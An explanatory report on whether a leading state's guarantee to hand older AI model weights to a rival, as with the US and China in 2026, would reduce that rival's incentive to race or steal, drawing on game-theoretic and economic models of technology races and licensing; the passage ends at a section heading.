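# Would a guaranteed trailing position in AI reduce a rival state's incentive to race or steal?

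## What is a guaranteed trailing position, and who has proposed one?

A guaranteed trailing position is the position of a state that is second in artificial intelligence (AI) and has a promise from the leading state that the gap between them will stay within a set limit. The leading state would keep the promise by handing over its AI models once they reach a certain age. This might calm a technology race, because a government that can count on getting a nearly leading model next year has less reason to spend heavily on catching up, or to steal, for a somewhat better model today. But the trailing state could also use a good older model to help build a newer one. No government has made or accepted such an offer for AI models, so any conclusion about it has to rest on theory and on what states did with comparable offers of other technologies.

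A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Training a leading model takes huge quantities of specialised chips, but the finished weights can be copied like any other file. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Most customers use a model without access to its weights, through an API (application programming interface). They send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, and the developer can monitor that traffic or cut it off.

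The frontier model is the most capable model that exists at a given time, released or not. The leader is the state whose developers hold that model, and the trailing state is the rival behind it. In late 2026, the leader is the United States and the trailing state is China. Lagged sharing means handing over a model once it reaches a set age, measured in time or model generations.

A trailing state that dislikes its position can race by spending on its own AI research to match or pass the leader. It can steal by breaking into a developer's network or recruiting an insider to copy the model's weights. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights and requires little more than a customer's access. The United States and China are already in a diplomatic dispute over distillation.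 According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China has replied that the United States wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.

The trailing state can hedge by accepting the older models while keeping its own research programme in case the supply stops. Hedging and racing look much alike from outside because they use the same engineers and chips, and differ mostly in scale and purpose.

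### A one-generation lag, with dates

Suppose the leader finishes three models eight months apart, in January 2027, September 2027 and May 2028, and promises to hand over the weights of each one on the day it finishes the next.

| Date | Leader's frontier model | Newest model the trailing state has received | Age of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Model 1 | None | – |
| September 2027 | Model 2 | Model 1 | 8 months |
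| April 2028 | Model 2 | Model 1 | 15 months |
| May 2028 | Model 3 | Model 2 | 8 months |

From the first delivery on, the trailing state is exactly one generation behind, but the age of the AI it holds varies from eight months to nearly sixteen.

If the leader instead promised a twelve-month delay, the trailing state would get Model 1 in January 2028 and Model 2 in September 2028, so it would be two generations behind between May and September 2028. Whether the lag is set in months or generations also determines who bears the risk of a speed-up. If the leader began to finish a new model every four months, a twelve-month delay would leave its rival three generations behind, while a one-generation lag would give the rival models only four months old. A leader that expects to speed up should therefore prefer a lag set in months, and a trailing state that expects the same should insist on one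 set in generations.

The promise also has to specify whether the lag starts when a model is completed or when it is publicly released, since a developer can finish a model and keep it for internal use. If the lag starts at release, the leader can extend it as long as it likes by not releasing the model. If it starts at completion, the trailing state needs a way to learn that the model exists.

The offer may be worth very little. If the trailing state's own developers can match each frontier model after six months, they would match Model 1 in July 2027, two months before the leader delivers it. The promise would then do little more than insure the trailing state against falling further behind. Judging whether the leader is offering anything requires comparing the promised gap with the one that would exist anyway.

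### What has been suggested

The idea of giving a rival older models comes up in writing on benefit-sharing, most of which is about how the wealth from advanced AI might reach people in countries that do not build it. One AI governance researcher instead describes benefit-sharing as a bargaining tool for the US government, and calls this strategic benefit-sharing. Among the many things he says Washington could offer are models one to three generations behind its best. He also describes other ways to limit what is shared. The US could share a narrow model built for health care instead of a general one, filter the model's answers, limit its speed or the number of copies, or grant API access, which can be revoked, instead of handing over the weights, which can't be taken back.

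He separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives the recipient something useful without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient. Power-sharing does change it, and his examples include giving the recipient the weights of frontier models or a veto over key decisions about them. He concedes that the boundary is blurry, and the weights of last year's model are hard to classify. They are behind the frontier, but the recipient could use them for many purposes, keep them permanently and modify them. He also thinks that a state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme may want power in return, because benefits alone would leave it with little if the giver later defected. This is a difficulty for lagged sharing, since the state would be making that very large sacrifice in return for a deliberately inferior model.

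The same proposal lists commitments that the US might seek from competitors, including stopping certain high-risk AI development and refraining from acts that undermine the American lead, such as stealing model weights. In return, he suggests offering a set of narrow models useful mainly for defence. A lag treaty would combine two parts of his proposal, the older generations of models and the end of theft, but he does not combine them himself and says outright that he has no specific agreement to propose.

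Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, come closer to proposing a guaranteed trailing position. They suggest that a leader could give its rival "all research product up to a certain date", or disclose particular milestones on a schedule, while the rival refrains from pursuing the most powerful form of the technology. They support the idea with a formal model in which such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. They discuss technical knowledge in general, from designs to training for foreign scientists. Model weights are an unusual case because a recipient can use them without understanding how they were made.

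### Guarantees with and without conditions

"Guarantee" can describe two different offers, and people often confuse them by citing the merits of one to argue for the other. Under an unconditional guarantee, the leader delivers models on schedule whatever the trailing state does, while under a conditional one, it stops deliveries if the trailing state races or steals. Stafford and Trager's pact is conditional on both sides, because the two return to racing if the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share.

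To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a frontier model is worth 100 to the trailing state, the leader's previous model is worth 70, and the best model the trailing state could build alone is worth 50. Without sharing, successfully stealing the frontier model gains the trailing state 50. An unconditional guarantee cuts that gain to 30, because the state already has the previous model. This remainder is the residual value of theft, meaning what a stolen frontier model is worth to a state beyond the best model it already holds or has received. The unconditional guarantee has no further effect, because a trailing state that steals or races anyway still gets its next delivery.

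A conditional offer adds a penalty for theft, because a trailing state that is caught loses every later delivery. The penalty is the difference between what a delivery is worth, 70, and what the state could make for itself, 50, so it loses 20 each time. A rival whose own models are also worth 70 would lose nothing. The penalty grows as the trailing state complies. If it lets its laboratories decline until they can manage only 20 alone, it would lose 50 per delivery. A leader might welcome that dependence, but the trailing state can foresee it and has good reason to hedge before signing.

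Someone also has to judge whether the other side has broken the conditions. Distillation can pass for ordinary use, states deny theft, and a state can easily describe a modest research programme as something else. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dismissed the prospect of verifying Chinese promises, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported. The trailing state, meanwhile, fears that the leader will invent a violation once deliveries become inconvenient. This is a form of the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will later be strong enough to break it without penalty.

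If the leader shares model weights, it can withhold the next set but cannot take back those it has already shared. It can end API access in an afternoon, so API access gives the leader a stronger threat but gives the rival a much weaker guarantee.

### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

Chinese models trail American ones, though most people describe the gap only loosely. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that China is "always months behind" on benchmarks of general frontier ability. She cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and says it has consistently put China nowhere close to catching up. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told reporters that they trail by "months or more", according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Benchmark scores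 of this kind cover only models that outsiders can test, not finished models that a company has kept to itself, so the gap between the two countries' most advanced models could be larger or smaller than the scores indicate.

Because China trails by only months, a guaranteed one-generation lag might, by the arithmetic above, bring it little that its own companies would not soon have, and a three-generation lag might bring it nothing. The offer could become more useful to China if American developers stopped releasing their best models, or if the gap widened. The gap is also small enough for China to believe it can catch up, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, who spoke at a panel reported on by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

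A lag treaty would also need a number for the lead that Americans would consider sufficient, and Qian asked people in Washington what it was. She started from an argument by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and she inferred from the policies that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". A government with that preference cannot easily promise a maximum gap, because it would have to reduce a lead that it has never agreed is sufficient.

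Official policy is in line with this. VOA reports that Trump has made clear he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. That is VOA's wording, but it is consistent with Trump's own posts. In September 2026 he wrote, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." The closest American policy comes to a lagged offer is in hardware, where Trump has said he wants only "older chips" sold to China.

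The US and Chinese governments do discuss AI, as a safety issue. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for dangerous incidents and to continue a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls super intelligence. Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails",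 with no details on content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent reported the most concrete result, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Nothing in these accounts concerns a transfer of models. Experts had told VOA beforehand that they did not expect the two powers to discuss technological cooperation.

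Beijing has also given no sign that it would settle for second place. Xi has pushed the country to build a self-sufficient AI industry, Mint reports, and a senior official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Alarm about AI has not changed this so far. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that four days before Trump spoke of guardrails, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival but did not call for a slowdown.

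### Satisfaction and subsidy

There are two opposed predictions about what the trailing state would do if it got the offer anyway, received last generation's weights on time, and expected the next set.

On the satisfaction view, the deliveries remove most of the state's reason to compete. It spends less on training frontier models than it otherwise would, its engineers adapt the delivered model for hospitals, factories and ministries, and its spies consider the leader's current weights less worth the risk of stealing. On the subsidy view, the state's researchers use the delivered model to write code and generate training data, learn from its design, and spend the money they save on building a model meant to surpass the leader's.

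The quality of the models a state builds itself would distinguish these predictions better than its total spending on AI, because a state that puts good models to wide use will spend more under either one. If satisfaction is right, the state's best model should fall behind the delivered ones within a few generations, since there is little reason to pay for a worse version of something that arrives free. If subsidy is right, the state's own models should overtake the delivered ones and narrow the gap with the leader's frontier. A state that is hedging would keep its models roughly level with the delivered ones without overtaking them, which would fit both predictions for the first generation or two.

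The number of theft attempts is a second test, though a noisier one, because the leader can count only the attempts it detects. The rival should make fewer attempts to steal the current frontier model if the guaranteed position satisfies it. If the guarantee instead subsidises the rival's own AI programme, attempts should continue or increase, because the rival can do more with what it steals when its programme is stronger.

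Either test needs a baseline, because a shortage of chips could reduce a state's training runs without changing its intentions, and an outside observer might mistake that for contentment. The baseline also has to predate any talk of a deal. A government that expects payment for slowing down has a reason to speed up first so that it has more to give up, and a later return to its old pace would look like restraint.

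## When would a trailing state gain by giving up the race?

A trailing state that accepts lagged sharing gets older technology free and saves the cost of its own research, but gives up its chance of reaching the most powerful technology first. It gains from the trade only if that chance was small or expensive to pursue. In Stafford and Trager's formal model of two rival states, which they label preliminary, this bargain holds only under fairly narrow conditions, and the leader may be the one to break it.

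### The bargain, step by step

Each state holds a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. In every period, each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research yields a discovery with a fixed probability, so a trailing state can catch up by luck. The game ends when a state reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough large enough to change the strategic situation permanently. Neither state knows how many discoveries away it is, and every advance at the frontier has the same chance of reaching it. After the game ends, the winner receives a prize every period and the loser takes a loss every period.

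Ordinary discoveries pay off before then. The states split the benefit of any discovery they both hold, so when the leader shares one that it alone holds, it loses half of that discovery's value in every later period. Research also causes accidents, which hurt both states no matter which one was at fault. Shared discoveries carry no accident risk, because the leader has already tested them.

Without a deal, the states usually race. Depending on the payoffs, either both keep going until one wins, or the trailing state drops out once it falls far enough behind.

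Under the bargain, which Stafford and Trager compare to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the leader gives the trailing state one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The trailing state does no research. If either side breaches the bargain, sharing ends permanently and the race restarts, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

The leader never shares the final discovery that produces transformative AI. A trailing state that signs therefore accepts that it will lose the main prize and suffer the harm of losing. In exchange, it gets a growing stock of technology that it did not have to develop, and fewer accidents, since only one state is doing research. These terms are harsher than a one-generation lag, under which the rival would receive even the decisive AI model once the leader had built its successor. The game does not include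 that later transfer, because neither state makes any moves after the breakthrough.

### Why the size of the gap matters

When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a state that is hopelessly behind should be the most willing to settle. It has no good reason to do research, and may drop out even if the leader offers it nothing. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

When ordinary discoveries are worth more, a state keeps researching however far behind it is, because even old discoveries are worth making. It would gladly take them for free instead, but a race against a rival that far behind hardly threatens the leader's victory, so the leader may prefer to keep the full benefit of each discovery. Sharing therefore requires a rival close enough to winning that the leader will offer to share, but still likely enough to lose that it will accept. Stafford and Trager conclude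 that when the rewards for coming first are high, the gap sometimes has to be neither too large nor too small for this to happen, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

Their worked example uses these values:

- A payoff next period counts for 95% of the same payoff now.
- A period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery.
- Each advance at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI.
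- Each state's research imposes an expected accident cost of 0.25 per period on both states.
- Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period.
- The winner of the race gets 1 per period, and the loser pays 4.

The choices in the table below are Stafford and Trager's results. The chances of winning are calculated from the rules in their draft, which does not include them.

| Gap in discoveries | Trailing state's chance of winning a race | Trailing state's choice | Leader's choice | Outcome |
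|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 | 24% | Accept | Share | Bargain holds |
| 3 | 17% | Accept | Stop sharing | Race |

At a gap of one, research is worthwhile for the trailing state because it has about a one-in-three chance of escaping a loss of 4 in every later period. At a gap of two, research is no longer worthwhile. The leader's decision depends on the value of a single discovery. If it hands one over, it loses 0.45 per period from then on, or about 8.6 in present value. If it keeps the discovery, it starts the race one step further ahead. When the gap is three, that leaves the rival with only about a 12% chance of escaping its loss, so the leader keeps the discovery and accepts the race, as it does at every larger gap.

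The trailing state races at those larger gaps too. A period of research lowers its payoff by 1.25, counting the harm from its own accidents, but adds an average of about 3.4 in lasting benefits even if it has no chance of winning.

Now suppose the penalty for losing is only 1 per period instead of 4. The trailing state would accept the bargain at any gap, since it has less to fear from coming second. But the leader also has less to fear, so it no longer shares at any gap and the bargain fails. Higher stakes therefore make a deal easier in this part of the model, because the leader shares only when it has enough to fear from losing. Stafford and Trager find the Goldilocks effect when discoveries come quickly, when their value falls in a middle range, when any single one is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and when the stakes are high. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap allows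 a deal.

The window in this example is one discovery wide. Other values give a wider window, but nobody knows where the United States and China would fall, because a "discovery" doesn't correspond to a number of months or model generations. Stafford and Trager say that they do not study how to measure research gains in practice. A gap stated in months can also mean two different things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also models a leader and a follower, separates the calendar lag (the time since the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stop and still be ahead). A follower that is six months behind but moves at half the leader's earlier speed would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Statements that Chinese models are months behind usually describe the calendar lag, but the leader's fear of losing depends more on the catch-up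 time.

### Cheating on the bargain

The basic game lets each state see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this for one side at a time.

If the trailing state can do research in secret, cheating is an attractive gamble. It may reach the breakthrough first, and if the research goes badly, the deliveries continue and it never falls further behind than it was when it signed. However, it has to pay for the research, cannot openly use what it finds, and reveals its cheating if it causes an accident. If the payoffs make cheating worthwhile, the leader expects it and never shares at all. Under other payoffs, the trailing state stays honest even though nobody is watching, for instance because the breakthrough is many periods away or because accidents are likely or very damaging.

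If the leader's discoveries are hidden, the trailing state cannot tell whether it is getting one old discovery for each new one the leader makes. Stafford and Trager therefore have the leader deliver one discovery at fixed intervals, whether or not it has made progress, so the gap between the two states changes over time. After a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to hand over, and since its rival can't distinguish bad luck from cheating, the bargain ends. The bargain can still last a long time if discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable and each has a low chance of being the breakthrough.

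Stafford and Trager conclude from these results that a bargain does not require perfect monitoring by either party. This is true of each extension separately, but they do not test a game in which neither state can see what the other is doing, which is closer to the relationship between the United States and China.

They also give two practical reasons to worry less about cheating. A trailing state could hardly conceal a very large programme, because its hiring and purchases would be visible. A leader could conceal a discovery only by not selling products based on it, which would usually lose it money. The second reason is weaker for AI developers, who can use an unreleased model in their own research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two competing firms whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A longer delay lets a firm build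 a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain unless the risk of disaster is high enough to restrain both firms anyway. In their model, the delay also postpones the firm's profits, so the firm is not simply profiting in secret.

### Why not just pay?

Money seems a simpler offer than technology because it can't help a rival's engineers understand the leader's work. Stafford and Trager examine a version of the game in which the leader pays the trailing state to do no research.

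A trailing state that is paid to give up the race stands still while the leader advances. As the gap widens, the leader has less to fear from a race and will pay less to prevent one. If the trailing state would give up anyway at some gap, the leader can stop paying once the gap reaches that size. The trailing state can foresee this, so it will return to research just before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it will stop paying one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first payment, so the two never make a deal. A single large payment at the start does no better, because the trailing state can take the money and race.

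Sharing technology avoids this because the gap doesn't widen. The trailing state could resume racing in the tenth year about as effectively as in the first, so the leader still has the same reason to keep its promise.

Payment works in some cases, including some where sharing fails. If discoveries are rare, the last payment may be so far off that the trailing state prefers to keep collecting payments. A payment deal also becomes safer for the leader over time, since a rival that resumes racing later starts from further behind. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is still distant. AI discoveries are coming quickly in 2026, but how distant a breakthrough might be is one of the field's main disagreements.

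API access counts as payment in this analysis. Stafford and Trager mention it as a way for the leader to compensate its rival without revealing how the technology works, and the rival's own knowledge would not grow while it used the service. Sharing model weights falls between payment and sharing knowledge, since the rival may or may not learn from them how to build something similar.

States could also agree to divide the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes windfall clauses, in which developers of advanced AI agree beforehand that the winner will share its gains. If the shared percentage is high enough, the race is no longer winner-takes-all and the incentive to deploy first disappears. A windfall clause between states would give the trailing state a share of the gains, which Stafford and Trager's bargain withholds. But the commitment problem would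 be at its worst here, because the winning state would owe the payment just after acquiring the power to refuse it.

### What the bargain takes for granted

The advantage of sharing over payment depends on the trailing state's ability to restart research at full strength after years of doing none. In the game, its chance of a discovery is 40% whether or not its scientists worked the year before. Real laboratories lose staff and skills when they stop work. If the trailing state received weights and closed its laboratories, its threat to resume racing would fade, and the leader could stop sharing, much as it could stop paying. A sensible government would want to keep some researchers working as a hedge, which the strict version of the bargain forbids. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could permit research in related areas that is not too close to the prohibited technology.

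The 40% also stays the same however much the leader has shared, because deliveries move the trailing state forward without making its scientists faster. But if last year's AI model can write code and run experiments for the people trying to build next year's, each delivery makes a return to racing more attractive, and a gap of two discoveries could come to resemble a gap of one.

Theft has the same effect more directly. In the game, a state can acquire knowledge only through its own research or as a gift. But if a state two discoveries behind in the worked example could steal one, it would then be one behind, where it prefers to race. The bargain therefore depends partly on the leader's computer security, which the game leaves out.

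The payoffs also leave out any concern about being second before the breakthrough. The trailing state minds losing the final race, but until then its income depends on its own knowledge and is unaffected by how much more the leader has. A government that disliked being second at that stage would need a better offer to give up the race.

Finally, each state in the model is a single decision-maker. Stafford and Trager say the game can also describe research by private companies, as long as a state can control who gets access to their technology. That may understate the difficulty for the leader. The companies that own the frontier models would bear much of the burden of sharing them, while everyone would benefit from avoiding a race. Stafford and Trager leave sabotage and additional countries to future work. A third country matters here because the leader's sacrifice restrains only one rival.

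### Deliveries that never stop

An unconditional guarantee removes the grim trigger, which leaves only the cost and the accidents of research to deter the trailing state from racing.

In a note on secret research, Stafford and Trager consider a trailing state whose cheating nobody could detect. With some payoffs, the state would still choose not to compete, because it would get the leader's ordinary discoveries either way and its own research costs money. An unconditional promise of a trailing position could therefore reduce racing by a state with poor odds and expensive research.

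In the worked example, a guarantee that holds even if the trailing state keeps racing increases its incentive to race. At a gap of two, a trailing state that breaks the conditional bargain wins the race 24% of the time. If the leader instead goes on delivering whatever is needed to keep the gap from exceeding two while the trailing state does its own research, that chance rises to about 36%, because the trailing state keeps the ground it gains in lucky periods and the leader makes up the ground it loses in unlucky ones. With the example's payoffs, racing is then clearly better for the trailing state than accepting second place. Stafford and Trager don't report this variant, and different payoffs would give different answers. But any promise that limits how far a state can fall behind makes it less risky for that state to try to get ahead.

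The leader also loses its reason to share discoveries. In the game, it shares them only to keep its rival from doing research. If the rival does research anyway, the leader loses each time it shares, so an unconditional promise to share would need something outside the game to make it believable, such as a treaty with heavy penalties for leaving.

### Models in which second place does not last

Fudenberg and Koh's main model has a very different peaceful outcome. Two firms choose how fast to advance, from a stop to full speed, while safety research improves at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Neither firm can share technology. In the cooperative equilibrium, the firm behind always races until it draws level. If the leader finds the risk worth avoiding, it slows down or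 pauses so the other firm can catch up, and the two then advance together at the pace of safety research.

The leader will wait for the follower only if it expects cooperation afterwards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival will keep racing regardless earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races immediately and 0.3396 if it slows down for the rival, so it races. The follower also has a reason to hurry, because the leader would find waiting less attractive if the follower moved slowly. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, the stable form of restraint would be a tie between the two countries, and a promise to preserve the gap would work against it.

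*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. It compares the harm from losing control of superintelligence with the value of winning safely, which it sets at 1. At some levels of harm, the leader pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it, a situation the preprint calls Subversion.

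Under the paper's formulas, that range can be wide. One example is a winner-takes-all race in which a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. With little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the leader pauses even against a racing rival once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.4 in the model's units. The trailing state joins the pause only above about 3.6, so between those values it races alone.

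That threshold rises as the trailing state falls further behind, the reverse of the Hopeless Laggard effect, because racing in this model adds risk but costs no money, and a state's carelessness does harm only if that state wins. Development is also free for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Stafford and Trager's model, research costs money, so the trailing state saves money by stopping. Frontier AI is expensive to train, which supports their assumption, but a government that considers AI decisive for its security may not care much about the saving.

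Lagged sharing could still help in Roussel and colleagues' model if it covered the decisive system. The winner's advantage in their model is smaller when the loser also benefits from the winner's success. Cutting that advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the trailing state's threshold in the same example from about 3.6 to 2.2. A promise that excluded the decisive system, as Stafford and Trager's does, would reduce the winner's advantage much less. Roussel and colleagues caution that real competition unfolds over time and that politicians also have domestic aims, such as winning the next election.

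### How a close rival behaves if it races anyway

A guaranteed trailing position keeps the rival fairly close behind, which matters if the bargain breaks down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a powerful technology before they understand it. Early deployment may win the competition, or it may cause a disaster that hurts both sides. According to the paper's public summary, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up. One that is very hostile and close behind will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the risk to both sides falls if such a state catches up.

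The full draft gives a rough rule based on the hostility between the states multiplied by the chance that the trailing state's inferior technology will work. Over a range of conditions, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie when this product is high. Lagged sharing would improve the inferior technology and so raise the product. It could make a hostile rival more dangerous if that rival doubted it would ever catch up by waiting. Stafford and colleagues note that helping the weaker side draw level or helping the leader pull away might reduce the risk, but they would rather look for ways to reduce the hostility.

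In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also consider how decisive a small lead is. Races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage makes victory much more likely, because both sides gain more by skimping on safety. At the extreme, where the better performer always wins and both sides know the gap between them, the leader's level of safety equals that gap divided by their hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.8, the leader accepts a 75% chance of disaster if it wins when the gap is 0.2, and none when the gap is 0.8. The Goldilocks effect requires a rival close enough to frighten the leader into sharing, but in a decisive race that closeness also makes the outcome much worse if the leader doesn't share.

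The trailing state would also learn something from each delivery about where the leader stood when it built that model. This should help in most conditions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge except when the race is highly decisive, because states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut back sharply on safety. They cite the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of the harm secrecy can do. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

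## Does an older model replace a rival's own research or support it?

An older model can both replace a rival's own research and support it. A state that already has a good model gains less by building a better one, so receiving an older model from the leader can replace research the state would otherwise have paid for. But the state's researchers can also use the older model to build the next one more cheaply, which supports the research the leader hoped to prevent. Stafford and Trager's game leaves out this second effect.

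The replacement effect goes back to a 1962 essay by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A monopolist that invents a better product loses its profit on the old one, so it gains only the difference. A firm with no such profit to lose gains the full profit from the new one, so it has more reason to invent. A trailing state with last year's frontier model is somewhat like the monopolist, because anything it builds mostly displaces what it already has.

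An older model can support a rival's research by writing code and producing training data. Researchers who hold the weights can also train the model further, or distil from it without a supplier limiting or monitoring their requests. But the weights don't include the data and methods used to produce them, and they don't provide chips, so a state that mainly lacks chips might gain little.

### Racing for a model worth 80

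Suppose the trailing state's own best model is worth 40 to it, a frontier-level model would be worth 80, and building one would cost 25. The leader then delivers an older model worth 65. The numbers are invented and all in the same unit.

| Situation | Gain from reaching 80 | Cost of the programme | Net gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Older model delivered, cost unchanged | 15 | 25 | −10 |
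| Older model delivered, cost falls to 12 | 15 | 12 | 3 |

Racing is worthwhile for the rival at first, but stops being worthwhile when the older model arrives. It becomes worthwhile again if that model roughly halves the cost of the rival's programme. The cost has to fall below 15, a cut of more than 40%.

Even in the last row, though, the net gain from racing is 3, compared with 15 before the delivery, so sharing has weakened the incentive without removing it. In this example, sharing could never strengthen the incentive to reach 80, because the delivery adds 25 to what the state already holds and can save it at most the 25 that the programme costs. A delivery makes racing for a given target more attractive only if it saves more on the programme than it adds to the state's holdings.

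That is more likely for a rival that could not afford to race in the first place. The state would not have started a programme that cost 60 unaided for a gain of 40. After the delivery, it would start if the cost fell below 15, a cut of more than 75%. An older model would have to be an extremely good research assistant to make a state that had given up start racing.

Receiving the older model can also change what the state aims for. Suppose a model worth 100, better than anything the leader has, would cost 70 to build unaided and 30 with the older model's help. Without sharing, building it loses 10, so the state aims for a model worth 80 instead. With sharing, building it gains 5, slightly more than the 3 gained from building the model worth 80. The state now has less reason to race overall, but if it does race, it tries to overtake the leader.

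Timing also gives the rival more reason to overtake the leader than to match it. Under a one-generation lag, the state will receive today's frontier model free when the leader finishes the next one, so a programme that only matches that model gives the state access a few months earlier. The arrangement never gives the state a model better than the leader's own. A guaranteed trailing position therefore mostly discourages imitation, the less threatening kind of racing.

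### Licensing to discourage invention

Companies sometimes make a similar offer to competitors. *Deterrence by market sharing* (Gallini, 1984) analyses an established firm that licenses its production technology to a potential entrant so that the entrant has less reason to develop its own, possibly better technology. The entrant would otherwise have to do research to get into the market at all, but with a licence it can start selling immediately, and research would bring only the improvement over what it has licensed. The established firm gives up part of its market in exchange for a competitor whose technology it knows.

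A leader offering lagged sharing makes much the same calculation as a firm licensing its technology, since it would prefer a rival with a model worth 65 to one that might build a model worth 100. But the firm can set the royalty, and a court will enforce the contract. A state that has handed over weights cannot charge for each use or stop the recipient from improving them.

Licensing contracts can partly remedy the last problem with a grant-back clause, which gives the licensor rights to the licensee's improvements. The economist Jay Pil Choi studied how such clauses can ease the distortion that arises when a licensor worries about creating a future competitor. He also examined the objection that they reduce the licensee's incentive to do research. Competition authorities dislike that effect, but a leader trying to prevent a race would want it. A lag treaty could require the trailing state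 to hand over whatever it builds from delivered weights, although the leader would have to show that a new model came from them. That could be difficult if the delivered model had only helped to program the new one, because the new model might contain no trace of it.

Whether licensing discourages research also depends on how far apart the firms are. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) models two competitors and finds that the option of licensing encourages research when their production costs start out similar and discourages it when one firm starts well ahead. If the gap is wide, the efficient firm can license its technology and spare the other a wasteful research programme. If the gap is narrow, each firm has more reason to invent because it could then sell a licence to the other. The wide-gap result supports the case for lagged sharing when one state is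 well ahead. The narrow-gap result is less applicable, since China would hardly race in order to license its technology to the United States.

### Distance from the leader

*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, presents a well-known model of industries with two firms that are either level or one step apart. If the leader moves a step further ahead, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so it never falls two steps behind. The model includes this exact one-generation guarantee to keep the mathematics manageable.

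This free technology doesn't make the follower stop its research. How hard it tries depends on what drawing level would be worth. It has little reason to catch up if level firms compete so fiercely that neither makes much money, and more reason if they can share the market comfortably. The leader stops doing research, because another step forward would only move the follower forward too. This assumes that profits depend only on the gap between the firms. An American AI company would have reasons to continue, because it also competes with other American companies and earns more from a better model. But the result about the follower is a problem for the satisfaction view. A government that expects parity to bring it security would put a high value on drawing level, and automatic deliveries would leave most of that value in place.

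*The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion et al., 2009) examined how established firms in Britain reacted when technologically advanced foreign companies entered their industries. The threat of entry led established firms to innovate more in industries close to the world frontier, because they could hope to stay ahead of the newcomers, but it discouraged innovation in industries far behind.

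Delivered weights would also compete, as an advanced foreign entrant does, for the hospitals, factories and ministries that would otherwise buy from the trailing state's own developers. If those developers are only months behind the frontier, as Chinese ones are, the British results suggest that many would try to beat the delivered model. In a country several years behind, developers might lose their customers and close. A close rival such as China would probably respond more strongly than the British firms did, because its laboratories could copy the delivered weights and start their own training from them. A British firm could take a foreign competitor's product apart and learn from it, but would still have had to work out how to make something similar.

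### Why a recipient keeps its researchers

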